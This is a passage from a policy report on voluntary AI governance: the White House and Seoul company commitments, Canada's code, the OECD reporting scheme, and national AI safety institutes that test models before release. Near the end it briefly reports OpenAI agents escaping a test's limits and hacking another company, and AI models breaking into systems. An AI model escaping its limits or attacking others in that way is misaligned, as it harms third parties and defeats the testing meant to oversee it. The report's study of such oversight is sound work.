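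Two of the four researchers scored every indicator separately, and all four then discussed the cases where the two disagreed. Before the discussion, the two had agreed on 363 of 480 decisions (75.6%). This is a fair result, since coin tosses would match about half the time, but the scores still depended a good deal on judgement. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to the vagueness of the commitments.

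The companies had promised to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with abuse of a company's services, but officials had not explained what that meant. To meet the researchers' indicator for this commitment, a company had to name such a team explicitly, and its documents had to indicate that the team had adequate resources, the authority to deal with risks, or both.

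Google and Inflection passed the indicator on empowering trust and safety teams. They had made trust and safety assessments part of launching a model and had authorised their teams to use a full range of tools against malicious users. Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI scored zero. Microsoft had a responsible AI council and Amazon trained its employees on fairness and privacy, but the researchers found no evidence that either had empowered a trust and safety team. OpenAI had set up a Safety and Security Committee, which a more lenient scorer might have accepted, but the researchers found no relevant mention of a trust and safety team. OpenAI came top of the whole study and Inflection came near the bottom, so their results on this indicator probably reflect what each had written down more than how much power its safety staff had.

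### What the companies could show

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI led with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%), Microsoft (73.3%), Amazon and Meta (66.7% each), and IBM (53.3%). Apple was last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023, the same month as the first commitments. Members averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. Wang and colleagues also found that the companies that signed in July scored higher than those that signed in September (69.0% compared with 44.6%). This is nearly the same finding, because the July group consisted of the six Forum members and Inflection.

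Membership in the Forum itself counted as evidence for two of the indicators on sharing information, which accounts for at most 7 of the 34 percentage points between members and non-members. Most of the rest probably comes from the kind of company that joins. The members are large, most of them build some of the most capable models, and they already publish long documents about their models. The gap therefore doesn't show that joining the Forum makes a company keep its promises.

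| Commitment | Average score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling AI content | 92% | Eight companies got full marks by default |
| Public reporting | 64% | All sixteen described what their models could do |
| Research on social risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection passed on trust and safety teams |
| Sharing information | 53% | All belonged to some forum; only OpenAI and Anthropic passed on sharing with government |
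| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every listed risk |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | Nobody passed on helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for reporting faults | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | The highest score among model developers was 67% |

The score for labelling overstates what the companies did, because half of them did not make models that generate audio or images and the researchers gave each of them four points anyway. Those points are worth 13 percentage points of a company's overall score. Even so, the eight companies that did make such models averaged about 84%, higher than the average for any other promise. Many of them followed an industry standard for documenting where images and audio came from, though Apple, one of the eight, scored zero.

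Default points also explain why the study has two averages for the security of model weights. As far as the researchers know, Palantir does not develop frontier models, so the promise to secure weights does not apply to it. The average is 22.9% if Palantir gets full marks for that promise and 17% if it gets none. Seven of Palantir's 14 points in the study's detailed table came from promises that did not apply to it.

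On either count, companies showed less evidence of protecting their models' weights than of keeping any other promise. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI scored highest on weight protection, with two points out of three. Only Anthropic indicated that it had a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. Protecting weights matters because someone who steals them can run the model without the developer's monitoring and can try to train its safeguards away.

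### What the scores leave out

A company that scored zero for security may still have protected its weights well. Only the sixth commitment was a promise to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven in full and still scored badly. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that publishing every detail of a security system could weaken it, and that companies may have shared information with governments that they were not free to disclose. But they argued that at least one company had published enough to pass each indicator on weights, so the others could probably say more without helping thieves. That is a good argument for more disclosure, but it doesn't show what the silent companies were doing to protect their weights.

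The scores can also be too generous. The researchers generally accepted a company's description of its own practice, and gave credit for a helpful step even when the company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for instance, got its point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The study therefore compares what companies promised with what they published, so a low score is a reason to suspect decoupling but does not measure it.

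It is harder still to tell whether the commitments changed anything, because the researchers did not score the companies before July 2023 or score similar companies that never signed. Salesforce got its point for protecting children for its role in a task force against child abuse material, but the source cited for this dates from 2019, four years before Salesforce made the promise. Every company described its models' capabilities, but would have done so anyway to sell them. The average score of 53.3% therefore cannot show how much of this activity the White House caused. The effect might be close to nothing for some promises and considerable for others.

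Wang and colleagues reported that their findings largely agreed with those of Melissa Heikkilä, a journalist at MIT Technology Review who used a different method. In 2024 she asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. She found more evidence of red-teaming and watermarking than of sharing information or rewarding outsiders for reporting faults. Disclosure may have become worse since the cut-off for Wang and colleagues' study. Average scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a separate assessment of AI developers, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to *What an Accessible AI Transparency Report Should Look Like*, published by the newsletter tairc.

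### Nobody's job to check

Wang and colleagues blamed the design of the commitments for much of this uncertainty. The companies made their promises in public, but nobody set up a way to monitor what they did or report it to the public, so the companies judged their own compliance. Meta said that publishing material about its models fulfilled its promise to share information. Salesforce cited a bug bounty, which rewards people for finding faults, without specifying that it covered the company's AI systems. The researchers rejected both claims. They praised Anthropic for a web page that matches each of its commitments with its actions, but noted that such a page does not prove the actions are sufficient.

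They recommended that future commitments specify a goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. They also recommended that governments tailor commitments to each company or its role in the industry, since it made little sense to ask companies that mostly do not develop models to guard model weights. They wanted signatories to report publicly, perhaps six months after signing, on what they had done and whether they would have done it without the commitments.

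These changes would make a pledge more precise and much easier to check, but no more binding, because a company that honestly reported doing nothing would face only embarrassment. More demanding terms might also have discouraged some companies. The researchers did not test that, but the White House would have had to consider it in 2023, when it wanted as many of the leading companies as possible to join.

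### Canada's code

Other governments soon used voluntary pledges too, and the White House returned to them with an accord in September 2026. Canada's innovation minister launched a code for advanced generative AI on 27 September 2023, fifteen days after the second group of companies signed in Washington. The Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct* (2023) said organisations were "encouraged to apply" the code's measures. In the code itself, published separately (Government of Canada, 2023), signatories "commit to adopting" them.

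Many of Canada's measures resemble the American ones, including red-teaming, watermarking and publishing a system's limitations. Nobody could have known by then whether the American promises worked, so if Canada copied them, it was emulation. But both governments may have drawn on ideas experts were already recommending.

The Canadian code was better designed in one way. Its drafters specified which of its 18 measures apply to developers of a system and which to the organisations that run it, with extra duties for systems open to the public. For example, only developers of publicly available systems are supposed to commission third-party audits before release. Wang and colleagues recommended roughly this approach two years later. But many measures are vague, with words such as "comprehensive" and "proportionate", and the code neither requires signatories to report on their progress nor names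 anyone to check it.

Canada's code had 46 signatories by March 2025, including six that had just joined, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada moves toward safe and responsible artificial intelligence* (2025). The signatories include the phone company TELUS, Mastercard and the body that regulates estate agents in Quebec. None of the six Frontier Model Forum members in the American study has signed. The government mentioned ChatGPT, DALL·E 2 and Midjourney when it introduced the code, but neither OpenAI, which makes the first two, nor the company behind Midjourney has signed.

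### The G7 code and its reports

In July 2023 the White House also said it would work with allies on an international code of conduct. The G7 had begun discussing one in May, at its summit in Hiroshima, so the code it issued that October was a parallel effort with American involvement, not a copy of the White House commitments. The code encourages developers to take 11 actions, from identifying risks to authenticating content. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) notes that companies have not signed on to it as they have to national commitments. It therefore obliges them even less than the White House commitments do.

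The G7, however, asked the OECD to find ways to monitor how organisations applied the code, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). This led to a voluntary reporting scheme, which opened in February 2025 with 39 questions about how an organisation manages risk. The OECD (2025) invited the first reports by 15 April, and 25 organisations eventually submitted one in the first round.

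Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, reviewed 24 of these reports, surveyed people who work on AI and interviewed some of those involved. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages, and most answers were general and hard to verify. Organisations often did not distinguish what they were already doing from what they planned to do. They described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave the figures, such as error rates, needed to judge whether the programmes worked. Part of the problem was that many questions asked whether an organisation did something without asking how. Bogen and colleagues still thought the exercise worthwhile, partly because writing a report can help a company find gaps in its own procedures.

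The OECD was more positive in its own analysis. It concluded that leading developers were taking "significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure, according to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025). The OECD based this conclusion on the developers' own reports, which it says it does not review or verify before publishing.

In May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched a shorter version of its reporting framework, aimed especially at small and medium-sized companies, and announced that more than 50 companies had pledged to take part. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* attributes the changes to feedback and a pilot. The OECD thus learned how to get more organisations to report, but the feedback could not show whether reporting makes AI safer. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies respond to AI risks, acknowledges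 that the new version is an improvement but notes that a company could still describe its risk management without naming any AI risk it faces.

By 19 November 2026, the OECD had published 35 reports since the relaunch, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and one from a preparatory school in South Korea. Meta, Apple and Nvidia do not appear in either round. Governments have been keener to support the process. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* counts 66 countries in the process's group of supporters as of March 2026. Delegation is slightly higher than under the White House commitments because an outside body collects the answers and puts them in one place, though it does not judge them.

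### The image-abuse commitments

In September 2024 the Biden administration announced another, narrower set of promises, to reduce AI-generated sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented (White House, 2024). Six organisations promised to source their training data responsibly and safeguard it from such material. Five of them, Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI, also promised to test their models repeatedly to guard against producing it and to remove nude images from training data. The sixth, Common Crawl, collects data from the open internet (ABC News, *Tech companies commit to fighting harmful AI sexual imagery*) and made only the first promise, the one that fitted its work.

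Wang and colleagues credited this announcement with adopting some of their recommendations, chiefly because it assigned different tasks to different companies. Their study came out the following year, so officials cannot have taken the idea from it, but they had a year's experience of the first commitments. The assignments were also looser than they appear. Much of the announcement described what companies were already doing. Meta, for instance, "continues to prohibit" the promotion of services for creating such images. The promise to remove nude images applied only "when appropriate and depending on the purpose of the model", which left the decision to the developer.

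The White House again appointed no monitor. The closest equivalent was Thorn, a non-profit that works against child sexual abuse. It planned to publish transparency reports later that year on a related set of child-safety principles that many companies had accepted. Those reports would document some of the companies' conduct but would not cover the promises about images of adults.

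## AI safety institutes, copied from country to country

The companies that signed the White House commitments of 2023 judged for themselves whether they had kept them. Later that year Britain and the United States set up public bodies with engineers who could test the companies' models, and other governments soon followed. Most of these bodies are called AI safety institutes, and few have regulatory powers. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar organisations in ten countries besides Britain.

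If emulation explains the spread of any AI policy, it should explain the spread of AI safety institutes. The British institute had the unusual job of testing new models before their public release, using access that the developers granted. Testing the emulation explanation means checking whether later governments copied that job or only the name.

### Britain and the United States

Britain's taskforce on AI started work in 2023 under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. That June, Rishi Sunak said Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give Britain early or priority access to their models for research. In November, at the Bletchley summit, the government turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. No law required the companies to give Britain access, and the institute's access still depends on their agreement.

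Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute has been highly effective. Its staff have found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release, and it has drawn skilled engineers into government on lower salaries than companies pay. Several other national institutes, including the American one, use Inspect, its free software for running tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to grow, so their assessment may be generous, but other institutes' use of Inspect suggests that its work is valuable.

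The US Commerce Department announced its own AI safety institute at the same summit and placed it within NIST, the federal standards agency. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), such institutes were supposed to combine research, testing, and guidance for companies and government. More than 200 organisations joined a consortium to help the American institute. The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, said in 2024 that all the leading frontier developers had committed to work with it on tests.

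American officials could not have learned from the British institute's results, since the two governments launched their institutes at the same event. They also had their own reasons to act, because most of the leading developers are American. It seems more likely that the two governments had the same idea than that one copied the other. Countries that created institutes later had two prestigious examples to choose from, but hardly any results from either.

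### What the later arrivals copied

| Body | Started | Money and staff | Main work | Legal power to demand a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | November 2023 | About $80 million a year; more than 100 technical staff | Tests before release, research, software | No |
| United States | November 2023 | $10 million a year | Tests before release, guidance | No |
| Japan | February 2024 | Part of a state IT agency | Guidance, test methods | No |
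| Singapore | Early 2024 | Grew out of a university centre founded with S$50 million | Test methods, including for Asian languages | No |
| EU AI Office | Early 2024 | More than 125 staff across all its work | Applies the EU's AI Act | Yes |
| Canada | November 2024 | C$50 million over five years | Grants and research through existing bodies | No |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Part of a state research institute; about 30 staff planned | Test methods, research | No |
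| France | January 2025 | Draws on existing agencies | Coordinates their evaluation work | No |
| India | January 2025 | Draws on universities and other partners | Coordinates research | No |
| Australia | Announced November 2025 | About A$30 million | Tests, advice to regulators | No |

The British figure in the table is inferred from a comparison in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which put the American budget at about an eighth of the British one. This ratio is strange, given that the AI industry is mostly American.

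Both the timing and the choice of example suggest emulation. The British institute published its first test results in May 2024, three months after Japan opened an institute with the same English name. Japan may have learned how to organise one, but it could not have known whether testing made models safer. Governments were also copying two countries of high standing.

The EU AI Office should not count as a copy of the British institute. The EU had been negotiating its AI Act since 2021 and needed an office to apply it, with enforcement powers that no safety institute has. The Office joined the institutes' network because it also had to evaluate advanced models. Counting it as an AI safety institute overstates how far the British design has spread.

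Most of the other institutes copied part of what Britain's does. Japan, Singapore and South Korea develop and run tests, but none of them has had Britain's steady access to unreleased American models. Setting up an institute was not enough to get this access. Britain already had Google DeepMind in London, and three developers had promised it access before its institute existed. A smaller country that asked OpenAI for an unreleased model would be asking for a favour, and OpenAI would have to decide how many governments it could trust with such models.

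Some differences between institutes that look like hollow copying may be sensible adaptation. Singapore's work on languages is a good example, because developers in California have less reason than Singapore does to check whether a model's safeguards work in Malay. A government can emulate others by adopting the name early and still learn by adapting the work to local needs.

### Britain compared with Canada

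Canada's institute has nearly the same name as Britain's, but its budget works out at C$10 million a year, perhaps a tenth of what Britain spends. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, distributes much of the institute's research money as grants, while the National Research Council, a government body, runs other projects. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) class Canada with France and India as countries that joined existing institutions together instead of building a new one.

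The British institute employs its own testers, who can start work within days when a company offers a model shortly before release. What they learn from one model helps them test the next. A grant-giving body cannot easily do this, because professors who win a grant choose a question and publish perhaps a year later, by which time the company has replaced the model. The professors may well discover something more important than the testers do, such as why a whole class of safeguards fails, but they cannot tell a minister this month whether a new model helps people make weapons.

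Canada therefore copied the British institute's name and general purpose but left out most of its original function. This was a defensible way to spend a small budget, since Canada already had strong AI research groups. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, pointed out that it might waste resources for every country to build its own institute. But the name could mislead, because a Canadian who hears that the country has an AI safety institute may suppose that officials examine each new model before its public release.

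### The international network

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leaders signed a Statement of Intent on safety science, and the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched a network of safety institutes to carry it out. The signatories wanted to "accelerate the advancement of the science of AI safety". CSIS noted that they had set no specific goals and no mechanism for working together. The signatories wrote only that cooperation "may include" shared research, best practices and joint evaluations.

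The ten initial members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement but took part only through the EU. Kenya had not signed it, but Raimondo and Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, confirmed Kenya as a member that September.

Kenya joined the network of AI safety institutes without having an institute of its own, so its technical work cannot explain why it was chosen. Diplomacy and geographical balance are the most likely reasons, though neither the Kenyan nor the American government seems to have explained the decision in detail. Kenya was a close American partner, and President Biden had received its president on a state visit in the week of the Seoul summit. It had also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and without Kenya the network would have had no African member.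 CSIS took Kenya's membership as a sign that more institutes were on the way.

Before the network's first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024, Adan and colleagues found that it had no formal procedure for admitting members or making decisions. They thought it "better conceptualized as a gathering of various different entities" than as a single entity. They recommended a secretariat, tiers of membership and secure channels for exchanging results. They also recognized why members might withhold their most interesting findings. Companies might refuse to let an institute test their models if it would share the results with nine others, and a government that discovers a model is good at cyberattacks may not want to tell the other members.

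The members have since run joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, in 2024, on Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had published. The testers asked it the same kinds of question, in several languages, about academic subjects and the contents of documents, and found that small differences in how each team ran a test could change the score. In a second exercise, they tested two other downloadable models in ten languages. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and an AI model used to grade the answers sometimes disagreed with human graders. A third exercise, in 2025, covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity in tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions.

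The members used these exercises to learn how to test models, not to decide whether a company should release one. The first two exercises used models that anyone could download. Pairs of institutes did the more sensitive work. Britain and the United States signed an agreement in April 2024, and later that year they jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

The lesson about small differences in method led to the members' first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which they completed when they met in Seoul in July 2026. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it is meant mainly for independent evaluators. It covers how to choose a test that fits the question, how to keep settings and scoring comparable, how to draw out a model's best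 performance, and what records to keep. A test that doesn't draw out a model's best performance can make a dangerous model look harmless.

Members also published their own papers. Singapore's institute wrote about testing a whole AI system, including the software around the model. Canada's argued for publishing as much as possible about an evaluation while withholding details that could help an attacker. The French body recommended that evaluators short of time first ask what decision their results could change.

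The network's two years of work produced useful and fairly precise technical guidance. Nobody has to follow it, because the network has no authority over its members, let alone over companies. The guidance may still matter to lawmakers who need to define a competent test. CSIS expected in 2024 that the EU AI Office might draw on the network's work when writing its code of practice for developers, and the Paris Declaration of November 2026 also relies on the network.

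### China's association

China, which signed at Bletchley but not at Seoul, is not in the network. In February 2025, on the sidelines of the Paris summit, Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which they described in English as China's version of an AI safety institute.

China's AI safety body is a coalition of universities, state-backed laboratories and research groups under the industry ministry, centred on Tsinghua University in Beijing. Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people, found that its main function was to represent China in international discussions. It did not test models itself and showed few signs of taking on other domestic work. Its leaders credibly said that it had the government's support, but its exact relationship to the government was unclear.

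Even its name differs between audiences. The name used abroad puts safety before development, but the Chinese name translates as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network".

On this evidence, the association copied the institutes' label and diplomatic role but not their main function, which is close to a textbook case of emulation. China wanted to join discussions that other countries were holding through their safety institutes, so it needed a body those countries would recognise as one. Singer and colleagues think the government backed the association mostly because it wanted to take part internationally, while its domestic priority was economic growth.

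However, the people who built the association were acting on an older concern, and they used a respected foreign model to get official standing for it. A small group of Chinese scientists had worried about advanced AI since the late 2010s, well before any government had an institute. The association's leading figures include Andrew Yao, who has won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, and Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister. Many of these experts seem sincerely worried about catastrophe, and the association focuses on it more than many of the recent Western-style institutes do.

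Several of the association's members test models, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Some of their tests cover content that embarrasses the state, and others check, as Western tests do, whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues found the quality of this work sometimes hard to judge. In June 2025 they thought the association might eventually lead to stronger oversight in China, but it had not yet done so.

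### New names

Britain renamed its AI safety institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after refusing to sign the Paris summit's statement. Ministers said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech and would concentrate on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. They added a team on criminal misuse. Hogarth, still its chair, said its focus had been on security from the start, and this was mostly true. The institute continued to test models before release. It also continued some research that few people would consider security work, such as large experiments on how AI models persuade people, which it says were published in the journal *Science*.

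The American change went further. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its staff kept the voluntary agreements with companies and the work on cyber and biological risks. But Lutnick also told them to evaluate foreign AI systems and to guard against burdensome regulation of American technology abroad. That September they published a critical evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. The following February, NIST (2026) said that the center would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the international network. When the center recommends a test, other members may reasonably wonder whether it is giving scientific advice or representing American industry.

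In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations* said the new name reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. By then the two best-known members had dropped "safety" from their own names, and officials in Washington preferred to talk about innovation. The membership stayed the same, and members kept comparing methods as they had before the meeting.

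Canada and Singapore still have AI safety institutes, although Britain and the United States have dropped "safety" from the names of theirs. Australia chose the name for its new institute in November 2025, after both countries had abandoned it. This suggests that the other institutes were not only following Britain and the United States. Once an institute has staff and a budget, the politics that led the original institutes to change their names may not affect it.

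The American body has since changed its name again. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that President Trump ordered departments in September 2026 to replace "AI" with "SI", for superintelligence. The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that gives very little indication of what its staff do.

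### Where the two leading bodies stand in late 2026

CAISI matters more to American policy than it did a year ago, and it is in poor shape. After the summer's disclosures of break-ins by AI models, the administration finalised voluntary tests of how well the most advanced American models can hack. Officials gave no immediate details of the metrics or of how they would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). In September the White House had still not published the testing framework (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

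CAISSI takes part in this testing, but ABC News reported in November that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. In April the government had hired a director and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed an account that three senior officials would move there because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

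Moving closer to the president might bring the center more money and influence, but it might also make officials reluctant to report bad news about a favoured company. With no published reports, outsiders can't tell which is happening. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to take AI outputs on "institutional faith" without evidence they can verify, and the same standard seems to apply to those who test AI.

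Britain's AI Security Institute has more money and stability. In September the government appointed Jade Leung as its vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). A month later HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. A government that had copied an institution only for appearances would probably not keep increasing its budget after changes of prime minister and party.

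The institute's access to models proved less secure. On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. Reuters, in *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), reported that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quoted a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

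The request lasted 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported on 12 October that the US administration had dropped it and that developers could again share models with Britain before release. Britain had no legal means of regaining access during those 17 days, and it would still have none if the administration changed its mind again.

### Is testing without powers worth having?

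A testing body can do a lot of good without the power to give orders. A company that learns before release that its safeguards are easy to bypass has its own reasons to fix them, since leaving them may lead to public embarrassment or worse. Voluntary testing can also begin at once, without waiting years for a law that might specify outdated tests by the time it passes. Companies may be more open with a body that cannot punish them. Governments also need people who understand the models, whatever they later decide to do. A new regulator would be hard to staff without the engineers the British institute has spent three years recruiting.

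Safety institutes can do some useful work without developers' permission. The British institute measured the hacking skills of leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found that two recent ones matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Governments can use this gap to estimate how long it will take for an ability found only in one company's closed model to become available to everyone.

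CSIS compared the institutes with the American road safety agency, whose crash tests and star ratings encourage manufacturers to make safer cars. But that agency also sets binding safety standards, can force recalls, buys the cars it rates, and publishes the ratings. An AI institute usually has to ask the developer for access to a model, and may not be able to publish the test results. The comparison is therefore a better argument for giving the institutes powers than for leaving them as they are.

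One argument against relying on such bodies is that if British testers found something alarming a week before a release, they could tell the company and their ministers but could not delay the release. The dozens of vulnerabilities they have found are evidence of skill, but the number that companies fixed and the number of releases that companies postponed as a result would be better evidence of safety. A company can also mention in its publicity that a government body tested its model, and customers may take this for approval. If this also reassures legislators, testing becomes an example of what the substitution view describes.

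Dependence on goodwill could also affect the testers' judgement, because a company embarrassed by an institute's findings may not give it access to the next model. Adan and colleagues noted that critics already accuse the institutes of being too close to the companies. There is no public evidence that British testers have softened a finding for this reason, but an arrangement that lets companies end the testing invites the suspicion.

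Companies have mostly welcomed the institutes. In October 2024 Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a letter asking Congress to establish the American institute in law, and an earlier letter from companies praised its role in developing voluntary standards. The letters could reflect either support for a first step towards regulation or a preference for a body that tests AI over one that regulates it.

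Some British politicians are now asking whether voluntary commitments are enough. On 4 September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister about OpenAI agents that had escaped the limits of a test and hacked another company. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked whether such commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering "additional statutory requirements". The White House made its request three weeks later.

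A British law requiring developers to submit models would help, but its effect would be limited. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. It would have much more trouble compelling an American company to hand over an unreleased model that the US government wanted to keep at home, and a company could respond by releasing the model in Britain later. The United States, where most frontier developers are based, could pass a much more effective law, but its testing body has about an eighth of the budget of Britain's.

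## The Seoul commitments and the companies' own safety frameworks

AI safety institutes can warn a company about a model, but the company still decides whether to release it. Twelve companies have published safety frameworks describing how they will make these decisions. Anthropic wrote the first in 2023, before any government required one. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that each would publish a framework.

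### How Anthropic's policy spread

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then promises, on 19 September 2023. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to protect it with a stricter set of safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic called these sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it did not yet know what models several generations away would need.

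Anthropic originally wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards were not ready in time, as quoted by PC Gamer.

Anthropic wanted other companies to copy the policy. It later described its hope for a "race to the top", in which companies would compete to have stronger safeguards and their policies would become industry standards or inform laws (Anthropic, 2026). The British government took up the idea within weeks. Its guide for developers, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published shortly before the Bletchley summit, put "responsible capability scaling" first among nine recommended practices. It advised developers to set risk thresholds in advance, commit to safeguards at each one, and be prepared to pause if the safeguards were missing.

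OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, lists what the companies' documents share. These elements include conditions for halting development, tests that draw out a model's full abilities, a timetable for testing, and plans for revising the policy.

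Most of this was emulation. Anthropic did not activate its ASL-3 safeguards until May 2025, so companies that copied the policy before then could not have known whether a developer would keep such promises once doing so became expensive. All three processes that DiMaggio and Powell described contributed: governments applied pressure in Seoul, specialists at METR drafted example frameworks, and newcomers copied a company that seemed to know what it was doing.

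### What the companies promised in Seoul

The original signatories from the United States were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia and 01.AI joined later.

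AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France. In it, the company would:

- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced it;
- explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds;
- set out what it would do if a model reached or crossed one.

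The companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the thresholds. The White House commitments of 2023 had contained no such promise. A company that kept the Seoul promise might have to abandon a model it had spent a great deal of money on.

Each company sets its own thresholds, so it could choose one so high that no model would reach it for years and still comply. The signatories were supposed to take advice from their home governments "as appropriate" and to stay in line with relevant international agreements. But the ministers who met in Seoul never produced the shared thresholds they had planned, so the companies had little international agreement to follow.

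The commitments rate low on obligation and almost as low on delegation. The companies agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments and academics take part in assessing their risks. They could also withhold information from the public if it was commercially sensitive enough.

The text also allows the companies to change their approach as the science develops, as long as they publish their reasons. This applies to all eight numbered paragraphs, including the one with the promise not to develop or deploy. A company could therefore weaken that promise later and argue that it had followed the text.

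According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said at the time that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany it. The magazine also asked the British government whether voluntary commitments were enough, since Politico had just reported that three of four developers had not given British testers the early access agreed at Bletchley. A spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

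### Who published a framework

The deadline was the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Naver and Magic had published frameworks by the end of 2024. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs in the last days before the deadline, though xAI's was only a draft. So at least 11 of the 20 companies had published a framework or a draft in time.

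The rush is good evidence that the promise had an effect, because six companies are unlikely to have finished such documents in the same week by chance. The effect of the White House commitments is harder to check because they had no deadlines.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of what the signatories have published, stood as follows at the end of 2025:

| Status | Original signatories | Joined later |
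|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Published nothing | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

IBM summarised its existing practices but did not set out a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's document covers AI that runs on its devices. The promise to publish by a certain date made no exception for companies that had fallen behind, though some companies that published nothing might argue that the commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and that they have none. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework in mid-2026, and neither government had the means to penalise it.

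### One risk in two frameworks

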